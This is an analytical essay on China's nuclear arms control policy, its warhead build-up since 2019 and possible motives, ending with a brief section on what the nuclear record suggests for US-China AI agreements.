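The American figures exclude retired warheads and are totals the US government has declassified, except the last, which is Kristensen and Korda's estimate. The Chinese figures are all outside estimates. Older estimates for the 1980s and 1990s were much higher, and using them would lower the ratios for 1982, 1988 and 1995 by roughly 40 per cent without changing the trend.

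### Whether the conditions were a pretext

China's conditions for joining arms reductions became more demanding, and then vaguer, as the gap between the American and Chinese arsenals narrowed. This suggests that the size of the gap was not the real obstacle. In 1982, Beijing implied that it would join reductions once the United States had halved its arsenal, which would have left about 50 American warheads for every Chinese one. The ratio fell below 50 in the mid-1990s, by which time the United States had also stopped testing and producing new warheads, but China then asked for more. Thirty years later, it considers a ratio of six to one too wide.

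Beijing has a partial defence. The 1982 condition applied to both superpowers, and Russia probably took longer than the United States to halve its stockpile. The United States also kept putting new missiles into its submarines, so neither had fully met the condition.

The ratio is also a poor measure of the danger to China. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 100 Chinese targets needs 200 warheads, whether it owns 23,000 or 11,000. The deep cuts of the early 1990s therefore did very little for China's ability to retaliate. Missile defences could have threatened that ability, and Beijing added them to its list in 1995. In this respect the longer list better reflected what a weak nuclear power should worry about. But the phrase "when the conditions are ripe" gave Washington nothing it could act on.

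The published conditions look at least partly like a pretext, in that China would probably not have joined even if others had met them. But weakness could still be the reason. A government that doubted its missiles could survive an attack would be unlikely to say so in public, and it could refuse with more dignity by complaining about unequal numbers. China could also have used that complaint to hide a plan to build more weapons or the party's dislike of foreign scrutiny. Britain and France were also weaker powers, yet they reduced their arsenals without waiting for the superpowers to come down to their level.

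Fu's condition will be a better test of China's sincerity, because China can narrow the gap on its own. In 2020 the United States would have had to cut its stockpile by 91 per cent to match China's. In 2026 the figure is 83 per cent, almost entirely because China has built more warheads. If China has 1,000 by 2030 and the American stockpile stays the same, the figure will be 73 per cent. If China meant what Fu said, it should become easier to satisfy each year. If it instead adds new conditions as this one gets closer to being met, as it did in 1995, the case that the condition is a pretext will be much stronger.

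Beijing has also become less even-handed in its demands of Washington and Moscow. On the day Mao spoke, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic and substantive reductions. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) quotes Li criticising that state for seeking the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", which is how American officials describe their own goal. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has the largest arsenal. China may reasonably fear American weapons more than Russian ones, but if that is why it singles out the United States, it objects to who owns the warheads as well as how many there are.

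### Scientific exchanges in the 1990s

These conditions do not explain why China is reluctant to take part in visits and dialogues, since those would not change the size of its arsenal. China has not always been reluctant, and the United States ended several of the early contacts.

In the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and nuclear test site, visits that Li Bin describes in the essay for Brookings. The American government had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site in return, but then refused. According to Li, Chinese organisers have worried ever since that Washington will block the return visit in any exchange.

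The visits seem to contradict two of the explanations, weakness and regime insecurity. China had far fewer warheads than the United States, and the Communist Party had recently used the army against protesters in Tiananmen Square and watched communist governments fall across Europe. If weakness or fear of subversion made all access intolerable, China would have refused the visits. But the Americans were guests who saw what their hosts chose to show them, whereas treaty inspectors have a right to return and ask for more. A laboratory tour also would not reveal where the missiles were. China may even have wanted to impress its visitors, because a small arsenal deters better if the rival believes the weapons work.

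In the mid-1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an official programme of technical exchanges. It broke down after a US congressional committee led by Christopher Cox published a report in 1999 that accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Chinese nuclear scientists then found it harder to get visas, even for other meetings. Li records the anger this caused among Chinese scholars but does not discuss whether the accusation was true. American intelligence agencies concluded in the same year that espionage had probably helped China's weapons programme, so Congress had some reason for concern. Scientists from both countries tried to restart the exchanges under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Li says they failed because the US government refused to acknowledge that the earlier programme had been "mutually beneficial". Such a statement would have helped to clear the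 Chinese laboratories of the charge that they had taken part to spy.

Semi-official meetings of officials and scholars lasted longer, and one series ran in Monterey, California, from 1998 to 2016. After Bush took office in 2001, the American government asked the organisers to take strategic stability off the agenda, which left subjects such as the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military's equipment department for buying Russian arms. Li says this department and its subordinate units supply much of the expertise such dialogues need.

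The Pentagon ended its support for semi-official meetings in 2019 because official talks were making no progress. Wu regrets this because the meetings had helped China prepare for official talks. They had trained young Chinese scholars and given officers of China's missile force a chance to gain confidence before negotiating officially.

Li, who takes part in these dialogues, lists American obstacles but not Chinese ones. In April 2006 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start a nuclear dialogue, but China did not follow through. Some Chinese strategists have also worried that their country has no experience of verifying arms control and that more experienced powers could take advantage of it.

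Even with that correction, China was more open to American nuclear scientists in the 1990s than it has been since its arsenal began to grow quickly. If the power-asymmetry explanation were right, China should have become more open as its arsenal grew. The priorities of China's leaders explain the difference better. In the 1990s they wanted to escape the isolation that followed Tiananmen and to keep trade growing, and contact with foreign scientists required them to give up little. By the late 2010s they believed the United States was determined to hold China back, and Washington had openly named China a strategic competitor.

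### American policy on acknowledging vulnerability

Li describes two American views on whether to accept mutual vulnerability with China. One regards China's ability to retaliate as "a fact of life", which the United States can recognise or ignore but cannot change by choosing a policy. The other holds that the United States must not accept this vulnerability and should offset it through damage limitation. Successive US governments have avoided choosing between them in public, while continuing to build missile defences and improve their ability to find Chinese submarines and mobile missiles.

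The United States accepts vulnerability to Russia. During the Cold War it did so largely through the ABM Treaty, which for 30 years prevented both countries from building a defence against a large attack, whether or not their leaders agreed with the principle. China has asked the United States for restraint and a declaration that it accepts vulnerability to China. A president could make that declaration quickly, and a successor could withdraw it just as easily. Chinese planners would be unwise to rely on it without limits on US weapons, so Wu asks Washington to make the declaration and limit its weapons.

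The record gives only limited support to the idea that China avoids talks because the United States has not given the acknowledgement Chinese experts want. Beijing was refusing caps on its arsenal decades before those experts began to press for it. In August 2026 the Pentagon's Elbridge Colby came close to giving it, but two months later China's Foreign Ministry still called disarmament talks impossible. This is weak evidence, because Colby was not announcing a presidential policy and work on Golden Dome continued, but it suggests that words alone will not bring China into talks on reductions.

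An acknowledgement might do more for risk reduction than for arms reductions. It would remove a Chinese argument against dialogue without requiring the United States to give up any weapons. The main drawback would be reduced confidence among allies such as Japan.

### The talks of November 2023

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control talks in several years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its build-up and to discuss practical ways of reducing risk. There was no second meeting; the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China chose not to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Beijing announced the suspension in July 2024, the same month it renewed its call for a treaty on no first use.

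Taiwan is not directly connected to missile notifications or hotlines. China's decision to link Taiwan to them fits the holistic view of stability, in which nuclear weapons are only one part of a political relationship. It also fits Tong Zhao's argument that Xi wants political acceptance first. Weakness explains the decision less well, because talks about reducing risk would not have exposed Chinese missiles or prevented China from building more.

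But the United States also broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although American officials had long treated such dialogues as useful to both sides. A government can therefore believe in risk reduction and still suspend talks to punish a rival. The Chinese case differs because much less was left afterwards. Washington and Moscow still had a treaty in force and half a century of negotiating experience, while Washington and Beijing had held one meeting.

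### New START's expiry and the quiet talks of 2026

That treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, but Trump turned the offer down. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. The United States had no negotiations under way with Russia or China as of December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

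The treaty's expiry weakened the American case for Chinese restraint, because Washington was now asking Beijing to accept limits it no longer accepted itself. The expiry could also reverse the trend in the ratios. In 2025 Wu warned that if the United States deployed more strategic warheads after the treaty lapsed, Russia would probably do the same. China could then cite the growing American and Russian arsenals as a reason to stay out, and more easily defend its demand that others go first.

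Contacts nevertheless continued in private. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had been talking with China about its growing arsenal and about an American accusation that it set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with the force of ten tons of conventional explosive. Such an explosion, if confirmed, would violate the test ban. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials of the five recognised nuclear powers also met in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the governments has described what they discussed.

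On 6 October CNN reported that China and the United States had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) said the Trump administration was pushing for the visits. CNA's summary of CNN's account, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), cites one source as saying that China had raised the idea first and that the discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) adds that Washington was also open to visits to test sites, and that Trump and Xi did not discuss the idea when they met in September. China was still refusing any discussion that might limit its build-up.

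Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed such visits. That could be true even if the two governments had discussed the idea. Both accounts are anonymous and may be self-serving. An American official might want to show that the administration's approach was working, while a Chinese official might want to avoid raising hopes of inspections or making Beijing look as if it was asking for favours.

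If CNN's source was right, China was offering to resume roughly what it had allowed in the early 1990s. That would be a real change from recent practice, but it would not bring China closer to letting foreigners inspect its missile forces. Visits to the test site could matter more, because they might help settle the dispute about 2020. In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed talks among the five powers on detecting tests of any size.

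Washington made such talks harder. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation against China at a public event that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational". In announcing the event, the American mission to the UN called the norm against nuclear testing an illusion. Whether or not China tested in 2020, Yeaw made the accusation in the same week that American diplomats were building confidence in private. Wu had argued a year earlier that criticising China in international forums only confirms its belief that arms control is a political weapon.

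### The Shenzhen statement

Xi, Putin and Trump met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth, in two sentences, repeats the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons.

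Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, Reuters reported. The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the summit could become a starting point but there were no grounds for expecting formal negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外長：核軍控對話近期不會重啓* (2026). The three countries had already been meeting with Britain and France since 2010 to discuss nuclear risks, but those meetings have produced no tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association.

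Xi's remarks went further on disarmament than the declaration did. In Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), Xi called for countries to prohibit nuclear weapons completely and destroy them thoroughly "over time". China has used almost the same formula since its first test in 1964. But Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins in.

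Xi's omission of the demand for American cuts is very weak evidence of a new policy. He was hosting two presidents at a ceremonial meeting and had good reason not to lecture them. Xinhua published only a selection of his remarks, and two Chinese officials had restated the demand just five weeks before. Suppose an observer saw a 5 per cent chance that Beijing had quietly dropped this condition, and expected Xi to leave it out of such remarks 90 per cent of the time if the policy had changed and 60 per cent of the time if it had not. The omission should then raise the observer's estimate to about 7 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the increase would be small under any plausible values, because a polite host would often omit the demand even if the policy had not changed.

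Xi also proposed, perhaps more importantly, that the three countries set up mechanisms to prevent crises and communicate during them, so that they misjudge each other less often. Chinese leaders have been slow to accept such steps, which would not require China to reveal or give up anything. But Xi also asked each country to respect the others' core interests and avoid challenging their red lines, and China suspended the last talks over one of those interests, Taiwan. The new dialogue would be worth more if it continued after the next American arms sale to Taiwan.

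Trump gave a different account of what China wants. On the morning of the summit he told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked in reply whether the United States would cut its own by 2,000. He called this "a hard thing", although he also said that a country needs only about ten. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, or fewer than three for every Chinese one. It would be far easier to meet than Fu's demand for equality, and China would freeze its arsenal in return. But the evidence for this offer is an offhand remark by Trump, and a month earlier Chinese officials had been saying publicly that talks were impossible.

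## What China's nuclear build-up since 2019 reveals about its motives

Whether Beijing would ever freeze its arsenal, as Trump suggested it might, depends on what it wants the weapons for. If it wants only to be sure of retaliating, it has reason to stop building at some point, but it may want more weapons or different ones if it aims to rank with the United States and Russia or to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan. Chinese leaders have said little about their plans, but some of their choices about which weapons to buy, where to put them and how ready to keep them suit one purpose better than another.

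### How fast the arsenal has grown

Outsiders rely mainly on two series of estimates of China's warheads. Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and their colleagues produce an independent one, based partly on commercial satellite images. The Pentagon publishes the other in its annual reports to Congress, most recently *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

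| Year | Independent estimate | Pentagon estimate in that year's report | Pentagon projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | – | – |
| 2020 | 350 | Low 200s | To double within ten years |
| 2021 | – | – | Up to 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | – | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | – | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | 500 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | 600 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
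| 2026 | 620 | – | – |

The independent figure for 2019 is from Zhang, the one for 2024 is from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024), and the last two are from Kristensen and Korda.

The growth of China's arsenal has slowed recently. *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the Pentagon already counted more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, and the Pentagon's estimate for the end of that year was still in the low 600s. To grow from 620 warheads in January 2026 to the 1,000 that the Pentagon still expects by 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year. That is close to the independent estimate of its growth in 2024, but almost five times the estimate for 2025.

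Outsiders do not know why production slowed. Corruption investigations have removed senior missile officers and weapons engineers, and some of the new silos had faulty lids. Chinese leaders may also have decided that they had enough warheads for the missiles ready to carry them. Only such a decision would reveal anything about their motives.

The two series are less independent than they look. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to new silos. Without that assumption, the forces it can identify account for about 460.

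American forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. US military intelligence estimated in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. Both numbers were far too high. The forecast made in 2020 was too low, because China doubled its arsenal in about two years by the Pentagon's count. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon habitually underestimates China, and quotes an American commander who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. That is true only of the recent forecasts. Even the highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would be less than half of today's American stockpile.

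China's supplies of nuclear material may indicate how large an arsenal it plans to build. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium for weapons. They think this could be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but that China would need new material to add another 1,000 by 2035. It is building two breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. These could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each.

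Beijing insists that the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapons material. Both reactors are also behind schedule. If China starts making plutonium for weapons, its support for an international ban on such production will be much less credible, and a plan to stop at about 1,000 warheads will look less likely. China has not reported its stocks of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. A wish to hide how large the arsenal could become explains this better than fear of a first strike, because the reports covered civilian material and would not have shown an attacker where to aim.

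### What China has built

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) divides China's warheads among its forces as follows.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel missiles in new silos | 320 | 150 | Continental United States |
| Older liquid-fuel missiles in silos | 23 | 71 | Continental United States |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 | Continental United States |
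| Intermediate-range DF-26 missiles | 300 | 100 | Guam, India, north-east Asia |
| Submarine missiles | 72, on six submarines | 72 | Alaska and Hawaii, but not the continental United States from usual patrol areas |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | Targets in Asia |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | 19 | – |

In 2019 most Chinese warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. About two-thirds are now assigned to intercontinental missiles, which suggests that the build-up is aimed mainly at the United States, not at India or Japan. This shift is consistent with China wanting a nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate. It is also consistent with a wish for status, since intercontinental missiles are the most conspicuous thing the superpowers have had in common.

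The submarines and bombers are less impressive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) describes continuous submarine patrols with nuclear weapons on board, but delays to the next class of submarine and the next bomber. Only one base had the new nuclear bombers, and a small force at a single airfield adds very little to China's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. China may want a bomber force for regional strikes, or because the United States and Russia both have one, but the bombers' 20 warheads are a small part of the arsenal and weak evidence of China's overall motives.

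The new silos are harder to interpret. Since 2019 the arsenal has grown by about 330 warheads, and the Bulletin assigns 150 to these silos, so nearly half of the growth may have gone into sites visible from space. The force therefore looks as if it was built partly for display, as Zhao's political explanation would predict. But Beijing tried to hide the silos at first, and became more open only once the force was further along. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, and a year later it paraded the vehicle that loads the silo missiles. A state that felt vulnerable would hide unfinished weapons and show finished ones to deter an attack, but a state seeking status might do the same, because unfinished silos would bring it little prestige.

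Many of China's silos may still be empty. The Department of War thinks China has loaded more than 100, while SIPRI puts the number in the hundreds and adds that China is completing 30 more silos in its eastern mountains. An attacker that could not tell full silos from empty ones would have to hit all 320 in the northern fields. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. If inspectors revealed that only 150 silos held missiles, and which ones, 300 warheads would be enough.

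China may be filling the silos as factories deliver the missiles, with no plan to keep an attacker guessing about which ones are loaded. Either way, the larger arsenal gives Beijing a new reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors could learn how many silos hold missiles, which satellite images can't show.

### Six models of what China wants

In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*, Logan and Saunders (2023) tested six possible motives by predicting what forces China would build under each one and comparing the predictions with its current and expected future forces. They did the same with five other kinds of indicator: China's sensitivity to American policy, its nuclear infrastructure, its doctrine and signalling, how it makes policy, and supporting elements of the force. They used Chinese texts, earlier scholarship and new open-source data.

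The study found strong evidence for three of the models and weak evidence for a fourth. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the models, not findings of the study.

| Model | What China would want | Support | Explanations it fits | What it implies for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Weapons that survive an attack and get through defences | Strong | Power asymmetry | China could accept caps once its retaliation is safe |
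| Nuclear shield | The same, and also to deter limited nuclear strikes and conventional intervention | Strong | All three | China could accept caps but would dislike some risk reduction |
| Great-power status | Forces more like those of the United States and Russia | Strong | All three | China would accept only equal caps |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single aim; the force results from bargaining among services, scientists and leaders | Weak | None directly | It depends on who wins the argument |
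| Theatre deterrence | Battlefield nuclear weapons, to fill a gap or gain leverage over neighbours | Least | Power asymmetry or strategic culture | China would protect its regional weapons |
| Superiority | Dominance over other nuclear powers, regionally or globally | Least | Strategic culture | China would accept only limits that favoured it |

The second-strike model most clearly fits the power-asymmetry explanation, since under it, American capabilities are why China needs more weapons. The shield model fits all three explanations. China may want a shield because it is the weaker nuclear power in any fight over Taiwan. Leaders with the parabellum beliefs that Johnston found in Ming China would want one to use force more freely. And a party that has promised its people unification might fear for its survival if American intervention caused it to lose a war over Taiwan.

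A desire for status is just as ambiguous. Ford finds that Chinese strategic culture makes China unusually sensitive to rank. But the Soviet Union also valued recognition as a superpower, so a rising power may want status whatever its culture. Insecure rulers can also use impressive weapons to win support at home.

The findings therefore give the power-asymmetry explanation good support but do not rule out the others. Logan and Saunders call the shield a stronger version of the secure second strike. Evidence for one model is often evidence for the other, since almost any weapon that helps China retaliate would also help it deter American intervention. The lack of support for superiority is more informative, because a state that wanted to dominate would probably need many more warheads than China has.

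Some newer evidence would change the scores. The Pentagon now believes that China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, so that it could answer a limited nuclear attack with limited strikes on military targets. Logan and Saunders wrote that a decision to deploy such weapons would be a significant shift in Chinese thinking. Such a decision would strengthen the theatre deterrence model, but the Pentagon's assessment falls well short of evidence that China has deployed them.

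China might not need a new design. Kristensen and colleagues suggest it could disable the second stage of an existing hydrogen bomb, as the United States did with one of its submarine warheads. Zhang finds that the build-up uses designs China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. If China conducted a small test in June 2020, as Washington alleges, it may have been working on a newer design. The test ban treaty's monitoring network recorded two small seismic events near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test but could not identify their cause, and a Norwegian monitoring centre could not rule out an earthquake.

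### Why the build-up came when it did

The Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang publicly complained about American missile defences in the 1990s. Yet, as Zhao points out, China did not expand its arsenal much even after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so a convincing account of its motives has to explain the delay.

The threat to China may have grown, as Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023). In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and the second state's response then makes the first less safe. The dilemma becomes entangled when conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones. For example, if the United States sent accurate conventional missiles to Asia to help defend Taiwan, they could also destroy Chinese nuclear launchers. China would respond by building more launchers,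 and Washington would then look for better ways to find and destroy those.

In *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, Leveringhaus draws on others' work to describe how American strategy might be unintentionally driving China's nuclear build-up. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Beijing saw this as a deliberate attempt to gain more conventional weapons that could strike Chinese missiles.

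China itself adds to the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. Crews can quickly swap the conventional warhead on a DF-26 missile for a nuclear one. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack DF-26 launchers to protect their ships and bases, and unknowingly destroy some of China's nuclear weapons.

Chinese specialists' writing supports parts of this account. Leveringhaus reports that Li Bin and Wu Riqiang argued in 2024 that three American technologies undermine China's deterrent: missile interceptors that are likely to hit their targets and are used together with those of allies; anti-submarine forces; and a planned satellite system that would track moving vehicles, including mobile missile launchers. If satellites could follow the launchers, moving them would protect them less, and silo missiles that China could fire on warning would become more attractive. This is an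 answer to Zhao's objection that silos are an expensive response to missile defence. But Li and Wu have long argued for American restraint, and they do not decide what China builds.

Zhang, who uses Chinese sources that few Western scholars have read, explains the delay differently. Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. A 1965 plan called for four types of missile, with targets ranging from American bases in South Korea and Taiwan to Moscow and the continental United States. After the 1969 border clashes, the Soviet Union became the main threat. The DF-3 missile could reach Soviet cities, and China rushed its warhead into production before testing it.

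By the 1980s Chinese leaders believed they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building nuclear weapons and producing material for more. China could barely have retaliated against the United States, but this did not worry its leaders because the United States had become almost an ally. After 2011 they came to see it as their main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new nuclear force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

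If these dates are right, the American treaty withdrawal in 2019 cannot have caused China's original decision, though it may have sped up the work. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan could reply that American defences and conventional weapons were already improving before 2015. Even so, the security dilemma seems to explain China's continued build-up better than its decision to begin.

Zhang's history also implies that the power-asymmetry explanation should account for hostility as well as weakness. Chinese leaders lived for years with being far weaker than a country they did not fear. They built more warheads later, when they were weaker than a country they saw as an enemy. Better relations with Washington might therefore reduce their demand for warheads even if the gap stayed the same. The history also shows that China can stop building when it thinks it has enough, as it did in the 1980s without signing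 a treaty, publishing its numbers or admitting inspectors. If Beijing again decides that its force is sufficient, Washington may get the restraint it wants but not the transparency.

Leveringhaus looks inside China for the cause of the delay. Under Xi, the party has given nuclear weapons more political and social value than ever before. It celebrates the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, which produced an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite between 1964 and 1970, and invokes its spirit to inspire workers in fields from space to high-speed rail. Xi has also linked the missile force to China's return to greatness. This emphasis on nuclear weapons fits the status model and began around the time that Zhang says Chinese leaders were changing their minds about the United States.

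Leveringhaus shows that the arsenal matters more in domestic politics than it used to, but does not show how many warheads this has added. A government can honour its bomb makers without building 320 silos, and it might promote pride in the weapons because it had already decided to buy more of them.

Cunningham thinks China most likely wants to remove America's ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, a military goal that China could in principle reach, whereas prestige has no such obvious end. Leveringhaus leaves open whether the new weapons mean that China is moving away from assured retaliation and no first use, and whether "winning wars", a newer task for the missile force, includes using nuclear weapons. Scholars also know little about what Beijing has learned from watching Russia, India and North Korea deal with the United States.

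More interviews may not settle these questions, because Beijing tells many of its own experts little and fewer specialists now talk to foreigners. Leveringhaus attributes the decline to retirements, the pandemic and tighter party control of universities, and expects the specialists' successors to speak less freely. That would make it harder for Washington to learn that China had become willing to negotiate.

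### Superpower practice without superpower arms control

China is adopting nuclear practices that it once criticised in the superpowers. It has large silo fields, submarines on continuous patrol, a small nuclear bomber force and, according to the Pentagon, a growing ability to launch on warning. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then confirm the warning. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do when launching on warning.

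An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so Chinese leaders might have 25 minutes to check the warning, decide whether to launch and get the order to the silos. They would have less time if the missiles came from nearby submarines. The warning could also be false, as in 1979, when American computers reported a large Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from an exercise.

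The change is far from complete. In April 2026 China told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert and raises that level only under nuclear threat and on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Analysts describe six stages between normal readiness and a launch order. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have up to 34 warheads on its missiles in peacetime, about 5 per cent of its stockpile, compared with almost half for the United States.

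These changes are evidence against the idea that a lasting culture determined China's old posture. Li Bin traced China's low alert level to a broad Chinese idea of security. If China gives up low alert within about ten years, the practice will have changed too fast to count as strategic culture by Gray's test. Chinese leaders could still believe in realpolitik after the change, because realpolitik involves adapting to circumstances.

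Regime insecurity also explains the build-up poorly. Rulers who feared disloyal officers would want to keep warheads locked up and far from the missiles. Xi has removed two commanders of the missile force and brought in officers from the navy and air force to run it, which suggests that he did fear disloyalty, or at least corruption. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges might make leaders less willing to arm missiles in peacetime. Yet China kept developing launch on warning during the same years. Its leaders seem either to have accepted some loss of control because they considered an American first strike a serious danger, or to intend to keep most of the warheads in storage until a crisis.

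Vulnerable silos give China the same reason to prepare for launch on warning that they gave the United States and the Soviet Union. China's military practice is converging with theirs because it faces the same problem, but Beijing need not accept Western ideas about how to solve that problem by treaty. The Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for a regular system of notifying the United States of missile tests, although China did give notice of its Pacific launch in 2024.

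It may be too early to expect China to accept caps on its arsenal, since the Soviet Union also built hundreds of silos before it agreed to limit them. But Moscow accepted a hotline in 1963, when it was far behind the United States. A government that plans to launch when satellites detect an attack also has a greater need for ways to correct a false alarm than one that plans to wait for a nuclear explosion. China's reluctance to adopt hotlines and similar measures is therefore becoming harder to explain by weakness.

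### Survival, status and a war over Taiwan

The prospects for arms limits are best if China is expanding its arsenal so that enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. The number it needs would then depend on how many the United States could destroy or intercept, so American restraint could make a smaller force sufficient. Zhang expects the extent of the build-up to depend heavily on the missile defences and first-strike weapons Washington builds. China would still resist intrusive inspections, but it might even accept a lower ceiling than the United States if a treaty also limited interceptors, because it would not need equality to be sure of retaliating.

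If China mainly wants status, it will measure its arsenal against America's. Logan and Saunders think Beijing might then eventually seek parity in numbers as well as quality, though the cost, the risk of accidents and China's wish to look different from the superpowers would hold it back. China would reject unequal limits but might welcome equal ceilings, as Moscow did in the 1970s, and Washington could reach them sooner by reducing its own forces. Logan and Saunders recommend presenting talks to Beijing as a mark of status above second-tier nuclear powers. The Shenzhen summit has since given Xi some of that status without requiring anything in return.

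A war over Taiwan would place different demands on China's nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter or limit foreign involvement in a conventional conflict. That aim is compatible with China's continued promise of no first use, because an assured ability to retaliate could make an American president hesitate to send forces even if China never threatened to strike first.

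Such a shield depends more on survivable weapons than on large numbers, so China could keep it while accepting a cap on long-range missiles. But if American fear of escalation helps keep the United States out of a war, China would be less willing to accept risk-reduction measures, such as hotlines and agreed rules, that make a crisis feel safer and so reduce that fear. This motive could therefore explain China's reluctance over such measures better than weakness does. However, the Pentagon does not publish the intelligence behind its judgement, and it has an interest in stressing threats to Taiwan when it asks Congress for money.

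What China builds next should help distinguish between the motives. Quieter submarines and better early warning would fit all three. Low-yield warheads for the DF-26 would do little to secure retaliation against American cities and would point towards a regional war. Large-scale plutonium production would suggest that China wants far more than 1,000 warheads, which might be a response to Golden Dome or a bid for equal rank. The best evidence that survival is the motive would be a halt in warhead production while the American arsenal was still much larger. The slowdown since 2024 could be the start of such a halt, but if the faulty silos and the purges caused it, production should pick up again once Beijing has dealt with them.

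## What the nuclear evidence predicts for AI agreements with China

China's nuclear stockpile is still about a sixth the size of America's, but its best AI models trail the strongest American ones by only months. If weakness makes China refuse limits and inspections, China should be easier to bargain with over AI than over warheads. The two governments have held enough talks on AI for a first, rough test of this prediction. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could change which country refuses.

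### How close China is

The gap is smallest in model quality. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and these are some months behind the leading American models. That gap can still be large if progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubled every six months, a six-month lag would put China at half the American level, and a 12-month lag at a quarter.

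China is further behind in computing power. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Bessent has an interest in making American controls sound effective, but he also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. In July, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

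Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, restricts their access to advanced chips there. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the next day that he expected remote access to be curtailed. The rule could slow Chinese developers. If losing rented chips forced a developer to release a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The developer would then be three months further behind the American frontier on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last.

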